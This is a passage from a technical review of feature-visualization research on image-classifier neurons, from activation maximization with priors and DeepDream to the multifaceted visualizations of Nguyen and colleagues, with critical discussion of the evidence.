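The second operation is a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. Without it, the search fills the image with fine, high-contrast texture. Yosinski and colleagues offered a tentative explanation. Natural images contain more energy in broad patterns than in fine ones, and in the first layer of the networks they examined, the five edge filters for the broadest patterns had an average activation of 90, compared with 5.4 for the five finest. A second-layer neuron that uses both therefore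 needs larger weights on the fine filters. The gradient passes back through the same weights, so it changes fine detail more than broad shapes.

The other two operations set unimportant pixels to zero. Almost every pixel has some small effect on the activation, and so the search draws patterns everywhere, including places where the main object is absent. One operation clips the pixels with the smallest values. The other clips those that contribute least to the activation. To measure the contribution exactly, one would delete each pixel in turn and run the network again, which takes 51,529 runs for an image of 227 by 227 pixels. Yosinski and colleagues approximated it from a single gradient as

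$$\left|\sum_{c} x_c\,\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial x_c}\right|$$

where $c$ runs over the pixel's three colours.

They tested 300 random combinations of settings and chose four whose results complemented each other. The one they considered best on its own used very slight decay, a blur every fourth step, and no clipping. For the gorilla neuron, some of the four settings gave broad, soft shapes and others gave fine texture or sparse outlines. These differences came from the priors, since the neuron was the same each time. Two different pictures of a neuron are therefore evidence of two triggers only if they were made with the same settings.

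According to Yosinski and colleagues, a person can nearly always guess a neuron's class from a set of these images. They based this on their own impression rather than a test with viewers. For most classes in the paper, they had selected four interpretable images, but they also put nine images for every channel and class neuron online.

### Total variation and jitter

Blurring affects the whole image equally. Another way to discourage noise is to charge for differences between neighbouring pixels. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, introduced this penalty, called total variation, for a related problem. They took all the activations of one layer for a given photograph and searched for other images that would produce the same activations. For a grey image with pixels $x_{i,j}$, the penalty is

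$$\mathcal{R}(x) = \sum_{i,j}\Big((x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2\Big)^{\beta/2}$$

The exponent $\beta$ determines how the penalty depends on the sharpness of an edge. If a row of pixels goes from 0 to 1 in one jump, the penalty is 1 whatever $\beta$ is. If it takes ten equal steps, the penalty is still 1 when $\beta = 1$, but only 0.1 when $\beta = 2$. With $\beta = 1$, the penalty is therefore no larger for sharp edges than for gradual ones, and the search left isolated spikes at the pixels that the network sampled most heavily. The penalty for a spike is small because its outline is short. With $\beta = 2$, the spikes disappeared, but the pictures looked washed out.

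*Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015) then used the penalty for activation maximization, with $\beta = 2$. It added a second penalty on bright pixels that rises with the sixth power of intensity, so a pixel at twice the typical intensity is penalized 64 times as much as a typical one. A strict upper limit on intensity was not enough, because many pixels ended up at the limit.

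Mahendran and Vedaldi also adopted jitter, which they credited to engineers at Google. Before each gradient step, the program randomly shifts the image by a few pixels, so only a pattern that excites the neuron at many slightly different positions survives. They argued that the early layers skip over many pixels, which makes the gradient uneven from one pixel to the next, and that random shifts even it out. For a class neuron in AlexNet, they used shifts of up to seven pixels. Jitter made the picture for the "tree frog" neuron crisper, with larger structures.

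Priors of this kind make images easier for people to understand, at least in the related task of reconstructing a photograph from a layer's activations. Mahendran and Vedaldi showed 13 people pairs of reconstructions made with no prior, a weak prior or a strong prior, and asked which was easier to understand. People preferred some prior to none for all four layers tested, and they preferred the strong prior for the deepest layers. No comparable test covered images made for single neurons.

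### DeepDream and the dumbbells with arms

In June 2015, the Google engineers Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka brought this research to a wide audience with a blog post, *Inceptionism*. They started from random noise and searched for images of classes such as "banana". This did not work well until they required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs.

Mordvintsev and colleagues' pictures for the "dumbbell" class always showed dumbbells with a muscular arm attached. They guessed that the network had never seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. They presented the case as a success for visualization because it exposed a mistake in what the network had learned.

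These pictures also don't show whether the neuron needs both objects or would respond fairly well to an arm alone. Testing this would require showing the network arms without dumbbells and dumbbells without arms, and the post reports no such test.

The post became famous for a different use of the same gradient. Instead of choosing a neuron, Mordvintsev and colleagues fed in an ordinary photograph, picked a layer, and changed the photograph to strengthen whatever that layer already detected in it. Mahendran and Vedaldi later wrote down a version of this, which they called caricaturization. If $\Phi(x)$ is the list of activations in the layer and $x_0$ is the original photograph, the program maximizes

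$$\big\langle \Phi(x),\; \max(\Phi(x_0), 0) \big\rangle$$

so each neuron counts in proportion to how active it was at the start. A cloud that slightly resembles a bird comes to resemble it more, which increases the activations further. The network had learned mostly from pictures of animals, and the clouds in one photograph turned into creatures that the post labels "Pig-Snail" and "Dog-Fish". As Olah and Satyanarayan (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, recall, Google soon released the code under the name DeepDream, and a small art movement grew up around it.

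These images are less useful for studying single neurons, because many neurons shape each picture. But they show that the result depends heavily on the starting image. Horizons tended to fill with towers, and birds and insects tended to appear in leaves.

### Odd colours and scattered parts

Even with better priors, the colours were often wrong. Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*, traced this to the network's weak sensitivity to overall colour. They swapped the red, green and blue channels of a photograph and started a search from the result. The search produced images in pop-art colours whose activations in the last convolutional layer differed from the original's by less than 1%. If such different colourings are almost equally good, a search will end at whichever is nearest to its start.

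Mahendran and Vedaldi noticed large green areas in their reconstructions and also thought the network was the likely cause. Their prior treated all three colours alike, so it would not have favoured green.

Many images also repeated the same fragment. Images by Simonyan and colleagues had repeated fox ears, and one fooling image for "remote control" had many buttons. To test whether the repetition mattered, Nguyen and colleagues deleted some of the copies from evolved images. In many cases, the network's confidence fell slightly, which showed that the extra copies had raised the score.

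The parts often failed to form a whole object. Reconstructions by Mahendran and Vedaldi suggest that this came from the network rather than from a failure of the search. When they reconstructed a photograph of a monkey from the activations of a layer near the top of a deep network called VGG-VD, they got several copies of the monkey's parts at different places and sizes. These jumbled images produced nearly the same activations as the photograph. Since the network responds in much the same way to an animal and to its scattered parts, an accurate picture of what excites a neuron may well look jumbled.

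Pictures from the middle layers were harder to interpret. Mahendran and Vedaldi avoided selecting the most interpretable neurons, and found that some patterns suggested objects or parts of objects but most had no clear meaning. They proposed that several neurons may have to be active together before their activity means anything. Yosinski and colleagues, who did select their examples, viewed single neurons more favourably. The difference in selection probably explains part of the disagreement.

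### Nine image regions for each channel

Some researchers studied real images instead of synthetic ones. Zeiler and Fergus objected that the method of Erhan and colleagues needs a carefully chosen starting image and doesn't show a neuron's invariances. They instead searched ImageNet's validation photographs for the nine image regions that most excited each channel.

A region contains many things, so they also developed a way to show which of them caused the activation. Their "deconvnet" keeps the one activation of interest, sets the others in its layer to zero, and works back towards the pixels. At each pooling step, it puts the value back at the position where the network had found the maximum. It then sets negative values to zero and applies the layer's filters, flipped. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this is almost the same as computing the gradient of the activation with respect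 to the pixels. The only difference is at the ReLU, where the gradient is set to zero if the neuron's original input was negative, whereas the deconvnet sets a value to zero if it is negative on the way back.

The nine regions for one channel in the fifth layer had different objects in the foreground and seemed to have little in common. The deconvnet pictures showed that the channel was responding to the grass behind the objects. Without these pictures, someone could have concluded that the channel had many unrelated triggers, when it plausibly had one.

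Zeiler and Fergus checked the method on other channels by moving a grey square across an image. When the square covered the structure that the deconvnet had highlighted, the channel's activity dropped sharply. They reported strong similarity within each group of nine images, and greater variety in the higher layers. Most of their examples supported the idea that a channel detects one kind of thing. But the nine images were only those that activated a channel most, so they can't show what else activates it less strongly.

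### Random mixtures of neurons

A month later, Szegedy and colleagues, including Erhan, who had led the 2009 study, challenged the assumption in a different way. They pointed out that anyone who inspects single neurons assumes that the neurons form a "distinguished basis", meaning that they are more useful for finding meaning than arbitrary mixtures of neurons.

Let $\phi(x)$ be the list of activations in a layer for an image $x$. The usual method ranks a set of images $\mathcal{I}$ by the activation of neuron $i$. In symbols, this picks out

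$$x' = \arg\max_{x \in \mathcal{I}}\; \langle \phi(x), e_i \rangle$$

where $e_i$ is a list with a one in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. Szegedy and colleagues replaced $e_i$ with a random direction $v$, which gives every neuron in the layer a random weight. They did this for a digit network and for AlexNet, using images that the networks had not trained on.

The top images for a random direction had as much in common as the top images for a single neuron. For example, one random direction in the digit network picked out digits with a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the whole space of activations rather than in individual neurons.

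The experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion. They judged the similarity by eye, published a few rows of images for each condition, and didn't report how many neurons or directions looked meaningful. The top images might also resemble each other for any direction if the layer gives similar activations to similar images, so that all the sevens lie close together, as do all the twos. The score $\langle \phi(x), v\rangle$ is then nearly the same for every image in a group, so the top images will mostly come from one group, whatever $v$ is.

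The experiment does show that a coherent set of top images is weak evidence that a neuron has a special role, because the top images for a random mixture of neurons can be coherent too. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) notes that later work did find that single neurons match human concepts better than random mixtures do.

### How many classes have their own neuron

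*Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (Agrawal, Girshick and Malik, 2014) argued that neither top images nor synthetic ones could establish that networks consist mainly of "grandmother cells". Some researchers had come to suspect this from the pictures of cat and face neurons. Even if a neuron's ten best images are all cats, they don't show how it responds to other cats. In a test set with 1,000 cats, a neuron could fire for only 100 of them and still have nothing but cats among its top images.

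They proposed a stricter definition, under which a grandmother cell for cats fires strongly for all cats and for nothing else. This can be measured with precision, the share of cat images among those that activate the neuron above a threshold, and recall, the share of all cat images that do so. Average precision combines the two over all thresholds, and it is high only if the neuron responds more strongly to nearly every cat than to nearly everything else.

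Agrawal and colleagues tested the 256 channels of the last convolutional layer in a copy of AlexNet. They used images of objects from 20 classes, cut out of photographs in the standard PASCAL collection, and took each channel's highest activation anywhere in the image. Only a few classes, among them bicycles, people, cars and cats, had a channel that came close to the definition. For most classes, the precision of even the best channels fell steeply at modest recall.

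They then tested how many channels a linear classifier needs to recognize each class. They ranked the channels by how much weight the classifier gave them, retrained it on only the highest-ranked ones, and compared its average precision with the result from all 256. The numbers below are for the network as trained on ImageNet.

| Class | Channels for 50% of full performance | Channels for 90% |
|---|---|---|
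| Person | 1 | 15 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 |
| Bicycle | 3 | 35 |
| Bird | 15 | 80 |
| Cow | 15 | 100 |
| Sofa | 25 | 100 |

Even for the easiest class, people, one channel gave only half the full performance. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that the layer has a few channels like grandmother cells but that most of its code is distributed, with several channels acting together to identify an object.

This is good evidence that most classes have no dedicated neuron in that layer, but much weaker evidence about how many features each neuron detects. A channel that responds only to wheels would satisfy the single-feature assumption but fail as a bicycle detector, because it would also fire for cars and buses. A distributed code for objects is equally compatible with neurons that each detect one part and neurons that each respond to several unrelated things.

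### A face neuron and a neuron for dogs and flowers

Yosinski and colleagues built a program that displays a network's activations live as the user holds objects up to a webcam. For a selected channel, the program also shows nine synthetic images, the nine training images that activate the channel most, and deconvnet versions of those training images. Users can move, cover and combine objects and watch the activations change.

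Channel 151 in the fifth layer of their copy of AlexNet responded to faces, although ImageNet has no class for faces. Its top nine training images all showed human faces, but it also responded to a cat's face when the researchers filmed one, and to lions' faces in a photograph. The nine images made the channel look more specialized than it was. Its triggers all fit the concept "face", so this is evidence only against the one-image claim.

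Channel 2 in the same layer responded most strongly to dogs' faces, but on webcam video it also responded to flowers printed on a blanket. Its nine top training images and their deconvnet versions showed no flowers, while the synthetic images partly showed them.

If a few hundred photographs of dogs excite the channel more than the best photograph of a flower does, the flower won't appear until far down the ranking. A synthetic image can show both, because the search can add petals wherever they raise the activation a little further. This is an advantage of activation maximization, which is usually criticized for producing images that show only one of a neuron's triggers.

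Dogs' faces and flowers have no obvious connection, which makes channel 2 an early candidate for what researchers would later call a polysemantic neuron. But the evidence is thin, because Yosinski and colleagues described the flowers in a caption without saying how strong the response was or testing other flowers. The channel might be responding to a round shape with a dark centre in both cases.

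They did not treat the channel as a problem for studying single neurons. Their main conclusion was instead that the representations were surprisingly local, with channels for text, fruit, flowers and faces where they had expected distributed codes. They acknowledged that not every channel matched a natural part, and recommended using several kinds of visualization together.

Yosinski and colleagues also published synthetic images that bear on the one-peak claim. For each of a selection of channels and neurons, they showed the results of four random starts. The four images differed more in higher layers, with a particularly large jump between the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected one. Erhan and colleagues had found nearly the same image from most starts in their small networks, but that result did not carry over to the upper layers of an ImageNet classifier. However, Yosinski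 and colleagues chose their examples by hand, partly for diversity.

### Two versions of one class

Wei and colleagues at MIT were probably the first to set out to draw different versions of a single class. Their examples include two "styles" of orange and two of pool table. A class neuron must respond to every version of its class, and Wei and colleagues thought the picture that Simonyan and colleagues had produced for a class was a composite of several versions.

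Their method relies on the structure of the last few layers. The score of a class is a weighted sum of the activations in the layer below:

$$S_c(x) = \sum_j w_{cj}\, a_j(x) + b_c$$

In AlexNet this sum runs over 4,096 hidden neurons. Because the sum is linear, the class neuron's score has no separate peaks as a function of those neurons' activations. If the network assigns two photographs to the same class, it would also assign any average of their hidden activations to that class. The different versions of an orange must therefore come from different sets of hidden neurons that all raise the same score.

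Suppose one hidden neuron responds to green peppers and another to red ones, and the "bell pepper" neuron adds their activations. Maximizing the sum tends to excite both hidden neurons, which puts green and red peppers in the same picture. To draw only green peppers, one can switch off the neuron that responds to red ones.

Wei and colleagues did this with real groups of neurons. They took the training images of a class, recorded their activations in the last hidden layer, and clustered them. The clusters corresponded to differences in scale, viewing angle, colour, state or content. For each cluster they made a mask $m$, a list with a one for each hidden neuron that is active in that style and a zero for the rest. They then maximized the masked score

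$$\sum_j m_j\, w_{cj}\, a_j(x)$$

so that only the hidden neurons belonging to that style could contribute.

To correct the colours, they added a prior built from real photographs. Alongside penalties on the norm and on differences between neighbouring pixels, it charges for the distance between each small patch of the image and the most similar patch in a database:

$$R(x) = R_\alpha \lVert x\rVert_2^2 + R_\beta \lVert \nabla x\rVert_2^2 + R_\gamma \sum_p \lVert \tilde{x}_p - \tilde{D}_p\rVert_2^2$$

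Here $\tilde{x}_p$ is a patch of the image and $\tilde{D}_p$ is its match, both adjusted for overall brightness and contrast. The program alternates between finding the best matches and improving the image.

The resulting pictures look more natural than those of Simonyan and colleagues, but some of the realistic detail comes from the patch database and not from the network, because the patches were taken from validation images of the same class. The clusters also came from real images, so the method could not discover a trigger that the photographs lacked. Wei and colleagues did not report how strongly each picture excited the unmasked class neuron, which would have shown whether the two versions were equally good.

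The same paper shows that the features visualized for a class can vary with position in the image. Wei and colleagues restricted the search to small areas of the image by masking the last convolutional layer. For "monastery" they got domes at the top, windows in the middle and doors at the bottom, while "terrier" produced a dog's head at every position.

They also tried masks that switched off hidden neurons at random, and ran each search from two random starting images. Different masks changed the animal's pose or species, or the layout and scale of the picture. Changing the starting image had a smaller effect on the style. Repeating the search for a class neuron from fresh noise may therefore miss versions that changing the mask would reveal.

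## 2016: The grocery store neuron and a separate image for each kind of input

In early 2016, Nguyen and colleagues proposed multifaceted feature visualization, which draws a separate picture for each kind of input that excites a neuron. Wei and colleagues had already drawn two versions of a class by switching off hidden neurons. The new method changes only the image from which the search starts. Nguyen and colleagues' opening example was the "grocery store" neuron.

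They presented the work that June at the 2016 Workshop on Visualization for Deep Learning, whose papers did not appear in the parent conference's official proceedings. The paper won the workshop's awards for best paper and best student paper, according to the page where Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune released their code.

### Why one picture came out mixed

Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the odd colours and repeated fragments in earlier pictures of class neurons came partly from making only one picture for each neuron. The photographs in an ImageNet class fall into groups. Bell peppers, for instance, can be red or green, alone or in a heap, whole or cut open. The objective rewards high activation of the "bell pepper" neuron but doesn't specify which group to draw, so different areas of the image may come to resemble different groups.

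A simplified neuron shows how this can happen. Divide the image into four regions, and let $r_i$ and $g_i$ be the amounts of red pepper and green pepper in region $i$, with $r_i^2 + g_i^2 = 1$ so that more of one means less of the other. Suppose the neuron computes

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{4} \max(r_i,\; g_i)$$

Each region moves towards whichever colour is slightly ahead at the start. If the search starts from noise, either colour is equally likely to be ahead in each of the four regions, so there are 16 equally likely results. Two of them are a single colour, all red or all green, and the other 14 are patchworks. All 16 reach the same activation of 4, so a patchwork is not a failure of the search, and running it longer would not help. If the search starts from a blurry green image instead, green is ahead in all four regions and the whole picture turns green.

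Nguyen and colleagues tried essentially this remedy. They expected that starting the search from the average of several photographs of one kind would make it more likely to produce an image of that kind, and that different averages would lead to images of different kinds.

### From 1,300 photographs to ten starting images

To find the kinds, they used the network's own description of each photograph. For the "grocery store" neuron, the procedure is as follows:

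1. Run all of the roughly 1,300 training photographs with that label through CaffeNet, and record the 4,096 activations in fc7, the last hidden layer. This list is the photograph's code.
2. Shorten each code from 4,096 numbers to 50 with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the codes vary most.
3. Place the photographs on a flat map with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep photographs with similar codes close together.
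4. Divide the map into $k = 10$ clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of $k$ centres and moves the centres until the assignment settles.
5. For each cluster, average the 15 photographs nearest the centre, pixel by pixel.
6. Run activation maximization on the "grocery store" neuron from each of the ten averages.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried averaging 1, 50, 100 or 200 photographs, and found that 15 worked best. An average of 15 is a blur of colour with faint outlines. They offered two explanations for why it helps. The average may supply a general colour layout that the search then fills with detail, or it may contain faint copies of all 15 photographs, one or more of which the search recovers. In some cases the final image did not follow the outlines in the average, which fits the first explanation better. For example, a cheeseburger and a milk can came out smaller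 than the averages suggested.

The search itself uses the priors of the previous year, total variation and jitter, with a small change. After each gradient step, the program looks for a smoother image close to the current one. In effect, it solves

$$x \leftarrow \arg\min_{z}\;\; \mathrm{TV}(z) + \lambda \lVert z - x \rVert^2$$

where $\mathrm{TV}$ is the total variation. A small $\lambda$ lets the result move far from $x$ and gives a blurry image, while a large $\lambda$ keeps it close and sharp.

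Nguyen and colleagues also introduced center-biased regularization to reduce repeated fragments. They reasoned that the gradient for an "ostrich" neuron both strengthens the ostrich already in the picture and starts new ones elsewhere. Their program therefore begins with strong smoothing, which tends to leave a single blurry object, and then sharpens mainly the middle of the image. Over three phases of 150 steps each, it raises $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 2 and reduces the step size. It then spends 30 steps on the central area alone and a final 10 on the whole image.

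The resulting pictures had far fewer duplicates, though some still had more than one object. The number of ostriches in a picture depends heavily on the prior, so it isn't evidence of what number activates the neuron most.

### Produce, a cashier and a storefront

For the "grocery store" neuron, the ten starting images led to clearly different pictures. The eight that Nguyen and colleagues published include rows of differently coloured produce, a scene with a cashier, and a storefront seen from the parking lot.

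Other class neurons gave similar variety:

| Class neuron | Pictures from different starting images |
|---|---|
| Bell pepper | One red pepper on white; several red peppers; yellow peppers; green peppers on the plant, on a cutting board or against a dark background |
| Movie theater | Rows of seats and a stage; the outside by day; the outside at night |
| Pool table | Balls on green felt, close up; a table on a white background; tables in dark rooms |
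| Bow tie | A tie on white; one person wearing one; two people; cats |

CaffeNet ranked "grocery store" only second for two of the pictures made to excite its "grocery store" neuron. It ranked "custard apple" first for one and "fig" first for the other. Nguyen and colleagues explained this by noting that many training photographs labeled "grocery store" show only rows of apples or artichokes, and arguably belong in the classes for those foods. A network can reasonably give both labels a high probability for such a photograph, and the usual ImageNet scoring counts its answer as correct if the official label is among its five best guesses.

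The objective allows this to happen, because it rewards a high raw score for one class and ignores the other 999. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues give the example of two similar antelopes: an image that maximizes the "hartebeest" neuron is likely to excite the "impala" neuron strongly too, possibly even more. They recommend maximizing the logarithm of the softmax probability $s_i$ when the aim is to find out what is unique to a neuron. Its gradient is

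$$\nabla \log s_i = \nabla a_i - \sum_j s_j\, \nabla a_j$$

where $a_j$ is the raw score of class $j$. If the network currently gives "fig" a probability of 0.5 and "grocery store" 0.3, the gradient is 0.7 times that of the "grocery store" score, minus 0.5 times that of the "fig" score, minus smaller terms for the other classes. The search would then move away from figs. With the raw score, it can draw figs freely as long as they also excite the "grocery store" neuron. The fig picture is therefore good evidence that the neuron responds to displays of fruit, but such displays do not distinguish it from other neurons.

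The method did not reproduce every kind of input. One bell pepper cluster consisted of stuffed peppers, but the search that started from their average did not produce a proper stuffed pepper. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that the neuron may give little or no weight to stuffing. If so, the failure shows a difference between what the photographs of a class contain and what the neuron uses.

### Starting between two photographs

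Ten different pictures from ten different starting images suggest ten peaks, but the neuron might instead have one long, nearly level ridge, with the search stopping at whichever part is closest to the start. A test in the paper's supplement helps distinguish between these two explanations, though it was designed to find out whether a start that mixes two facets leads to a mixed picture.

Nguyen and colleagues picked two training photographs at random from different clusters of the same class and made eight blends between them. Each blend has the form

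$$x_t = (1 - t)\,x_A + t\,x_B$$

with $t$ rising from near 0 to near 1. They then ran activation maximization from both photographs and all eight blends, with the same settings each time. On a level ridge, a blend should lead to an intermediate picture. If there is a single peak, every start should lead to the same picture. With two separate peaks, the result should switch from one picture to the other somewhere along the series.

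For the "ostrich" neuron, one photograph showed large ostrich heads against a blue sky and the other showed ostriches on a grassy plain, seen from afar. Some blends produced the first type of scene and others the second, but none produced a mixture, even though each starting image contained both. The results did not preserve the details of the original photographs, and both types showed more than one ostrich.

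The other two published examples were less clear. For "fishing reel", the two photographs showed a fisherman against water and sky and a fish on grass, and again the search mostly produced one or the other. But the first two images in the series, which were closest to the fisherman photograph, led to a close-up of a reel, and Nguyen and colleagues did not know why. The fisherman first appeared at the third image. In the fish pictures, the search added more fish and no reels, although it was maximizing the "fishing reel" neuron.

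For "bell pepper", the two photographs showed a stuffed pepper and a pepper cut open, but all the starting images seemed to lead to a whole pepper. Nguyen and colleagues considered several possible reasons. Whole, stuffed and cut peppers share shiny skin and colours, so the starting image may not steer the optimization strongly enough towards its own kind. The network may never have learned to associate stuffing with peppers. Or, since whole peppers are much more common in the training set, the optimization may lead to them from a much larger range of starting images.

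The ostrich result is good evidence of at least two peaks, but three pairs of photographs are a small sample. The search also uses a smoothness prior, so the peaks it finds are, strictly speaking, peaks of the activation and the prior combined.

The test also helps explain why random starts had given a different impression in 2009. Those starting images all resembled one another, while the cluster averages differ in colour and layout, and each is close to a group of photographs that the class neuron is trained to recognize.

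### Hidden neurons and a turtle with goggles

Hidden neurons have no labelled photographs, so for each one Nguyen and colleagues took the 1,000 images or image patches from ImageNet's 50,000-image validation set that activated it most. They grouped these by the activations of the neuron's own layer instead of fc7. For a convolutional layer, they used the activations of all the channels at one position, which is 384 numbers in the third layer. The remaining steps were the same.

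In the first two layers, the pictures didn't differ noticeably when the starting image changed. From the third layer on, they differed, at first in rotation, pose and colour, then in the number of objects, and in the highest layers in the type of object or scene. This fits the general finding that higher layers tolerate larger changes in the image. The results for the first two layers don't support the claim in Nguyen and colleagues' introduction that neurons at all levels are multifaceted.

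A neuron's preferred inputs may also be more varied than the pictures generated for it. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) argued in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* that methods relying on the choice of starting image underestimate this variety, even in fairly low layers.

Many pictures for the hidden neurons in the two fully connected layers, fc6 and fc7, seemed to blend unrelated things, unlike those for the convolutional channels and the class neurons. The main example is a neuron in fc6 whose picture looks like a combination of a scuba diver and a turtle. The 15 validation images that activated it most included turtles and scuba divers, but also whales and sharks, so Nguyen and colleagues suggested that it might be a "something underwater" neuron.

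That description does not cover the rest of the top 1,000, which also included bells, human faces and trucks. When the search started from an average of human faces or of automobiles, it still produced nearly the same picture, something like a turtle wearing goggles. For a second fc6 neuron, the search turned starting images that included a white photocopier and a truck into much the same yellow dog, which seemed to be merged with a bathtub. Some fc7 neurons also had one dominant picture, such as an arch or a brownish bird, but those pictures looked less like mixtures of different objects.

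The 2009 reasoning was that similar results from different starting images suggest the neuron has a single peak. The turtle neuron is a reason to be cautious about inferring a single feature from this. Its starting images were much more varied than random noise and still converged, yet the real images that excited it had no obvious common theme.

The cat-and-car neuron described earlier, with weights $u + v$, shows how both can be true. Its top real images would be cats and cars, but no starting image would lead to a picture of only one of them. Starting from a photograph of a cat adds car parts, and starting from a car adds cat parts, so both searches end at the same superimposed picture. For the neuron $\max(u \cdot x,\, v \cdot x)$, which has the same two triggers, the search can produce a clean picture of each.

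Starting from different average images can therefore separate triggers that would occupy the same pixels, such as a red pepper and a green one, but not triggers that can appear together and jointly raise the neuron's activation, such as a turtle and goggles. So the method works best on class neurons, whose variety is known in advance from the labelled photographs, and may fail on hidden neurons that combine unrelated things.

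Searches from different starting points can also converge on one image when a neuron has a single trigger but responds strongly to many images. Cadena and colleagues simulated an imperfect version of the complex cell that Hubel and Wiesel had found in the cat. The simulated cell responded to light and dark stripes at more than 80% of its maximum wherever they fell, but it responded very slightly more strongly at one position. Four of six random starts ended at that position. A researcher who saw only those four images would have concluded that the cell needs its stripes in one exact place.

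### Several triggers or one shared detail

The variety in the turtle neuron's top images might also be misleading. Bells, goggles, heads and wheels all have rounded outlines, and the neuron might respond only to those outlines. Zeiler and Fergus found such a case in 2013, when nine seemingly unrelated photographs all contained grass.

Nguyen and colleagues tried to settle the matter with two methods that trace an activation back to the pixels responsible for it. The first, Zeiler and Fergus's deconvnet, produced images too noisy to interpret. The second, layer-wise relevance propagation, divides a neuron's activation among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, and repeats this layer by layer down to the image. Its maps highlighted the outlines of divers, sharks and turtles, but also of a metal bell, human heads and car wheels.

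These maps fit at least three explanations. The neuron might respond to several unrelated kinds of object. It might respond to a curved outline shaped vaguely like goggles, which most of the images contain at various sizes. Or it might be part of a distributed code, in which only the pattern across many neurons has meaning. In one version of the paper, Nguyen and colleagues conclude that it is "unclear exactly what feature this neuron detects". In the workshop version, they propose that the neuron may combine several concepts but has a main facet, the turtle with goggles.

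A more direct experiment could have helped separate the first two explanations. If curved outlines were all that mattered, plain rings should excite the neuron about as much as turtles do, and trucks without visible wheels should not excite it at all. Nguyen and colleagues did not report such a test.

They also did not report how far the activation falls between the first image and the thousandth. The top 1,000 images are 2% of the validation set, and a neuron may respond to the last of them only weakly. The validation set has only 50 photographs per class, so at least 950 of the top 1,000 images for any class neuron must come from other classes. It is therefore not surprising that the "ostrich" neuron's top images in the same test included leopards and lizards.

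The trucks and bells of the turtle neuron may likewise be weak triggers. Nguyen and colleagues tried smaller sets of 25 to 150 images and saw no improvement in the pictures, but did not describe what these sets contained. The turtles, divers, whales and sharks are less likely to be weak triggers, since they were among the 15 strongest images, and those four share a concept.

### Clusters that depend on the photographs

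Only the last of the six steps for a class neuron involves the neuron itself. The first five take all the training photographs with a given label, including any that activate the neuron weakly, and group them by the activations of the whole fc7 layer. For a hidden neuron, the choice of images depends on its activation, but the grouping again uses the entire layer.

This clustering can separate photographs by properties that the neuron ignores. Suppose one fc7 neuron responds to blue backgrounds and has a weight of zero in the score for "fishing reel". Photographs taken at sea would still form their own cluster, and their average would be blue. Changing that colour would not raise the score, so the final picture would show a reel on a blue background. The ten pictures for "fishing reel" include reels on white, dark, ocean-blue and forest-green backgrounds. Some of these backgrounds may reflect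 variety in the photographs rather than anything the neuron detects.

In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) grouped images by how much each neuron in the layer below contributes to the chosen neuron. They found that this separates the neuron's triggers better than grouping by the layer's activations.

Nguyen and colleagues also chose the number of clusters by hand, setting $k$ to 10. K-means then divides any set of points into ten groups, whether or not the points form groups, so a class with three kinds of photograph gets ten clusters, as does a class with thirty. The researchers called finding the true number of facets an important open problem. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) uses a clustering method that infers the number from the density of the points.

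The map made by t-SNE adds a further complication. The method first turns distances into probabilities. If $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the codes of photographs $i$ and $j$, the probability that $i$ would pick $j$ as a neighbour is

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-d_{ik}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

where $\sigma_i$ sets how wide a neighbourhood counts. It then arranges the points on the map so that similar probabilities, computed from the distances on the map, match these as closely as possible. Adding a constant $C$ to every squared distance multiplies the top and the bottom of the fraction by the same factor, $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels out. The map therefore stays the same.

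Suppose photographs in the same group are 1 apart and photographs in different groups are 2 apart, so the squared distances are 1 and 4. Adding 96 to each gives 97 and 100, or distances of about 9.85 and 10. The distances within and between groups now hardly differ, but t-SNE can draw the groups just as far apart as before.

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, used this property to prove that any clearly clustered map could also have come from data with almost no separation between the clusters. Gaps on such a map are therefore weak evidence that the network's codes separate bell peppers into distinct kinds. The bell pepper clusters may still be real, and their photographs do look different.

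Nguyen and colleagues could defend the procedure on the grounds that the clusters only supply starting images. If a cluster does not match anything the neuron responds to, the search should move away from it, and sometimes it did. The "ostrich" neuron produced ostriches even when the search started from an average of other birds, or of wild dogs, cows and giraffes. So the starting image does not fully determine the result, and a picture that stays close to its start is at least compatible with what the neuron responds to. But the starting image can still determine properties that do not affect the neuron's activation, such as a background colour, because changing them would not increase the activation.

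### Who judged the pictures

Nguyen and colleagues believed that their images were the most recognizable yet made by activation maximization, though they acknowledged that this was subjective. They compared their method with earlier ones on classes from earlier papers, so they could not pick classes that favored their own. However, they chose the hidden neurons by hand to show diversity, and also hand-picked many of the class neuron examples. The paper therefore shows that some neurons have very different pictures, but does not estimate how common such neurons are.

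In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020), Gale, Martin and colleagues tested how recognizable synthetic images are to people. They showed volunteers panels of 100 synthetic images, each panel for one neuron of AlexNet, and asked whether the images in a panel had an object, animal or place in common. For 59.3% of the class neurons, at least 80% of the volunteers agreed that they did. The same was true for only 3.1% of the neurons in the hidden layer fc6. The images came from a newer method, so these figures do not measure the quality of the 2016 pictures, but they support the contrast that Nguyen and colleagues had seen by eye between class neurons and fc6 neurons.

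Earlier work by Nguyen and colleagues on unrecognizable images had suggested that classifiers learn only a few distinguishing features per class. Better pictures led them to argue that classifiers also learn the overall structure, details and context of objects.

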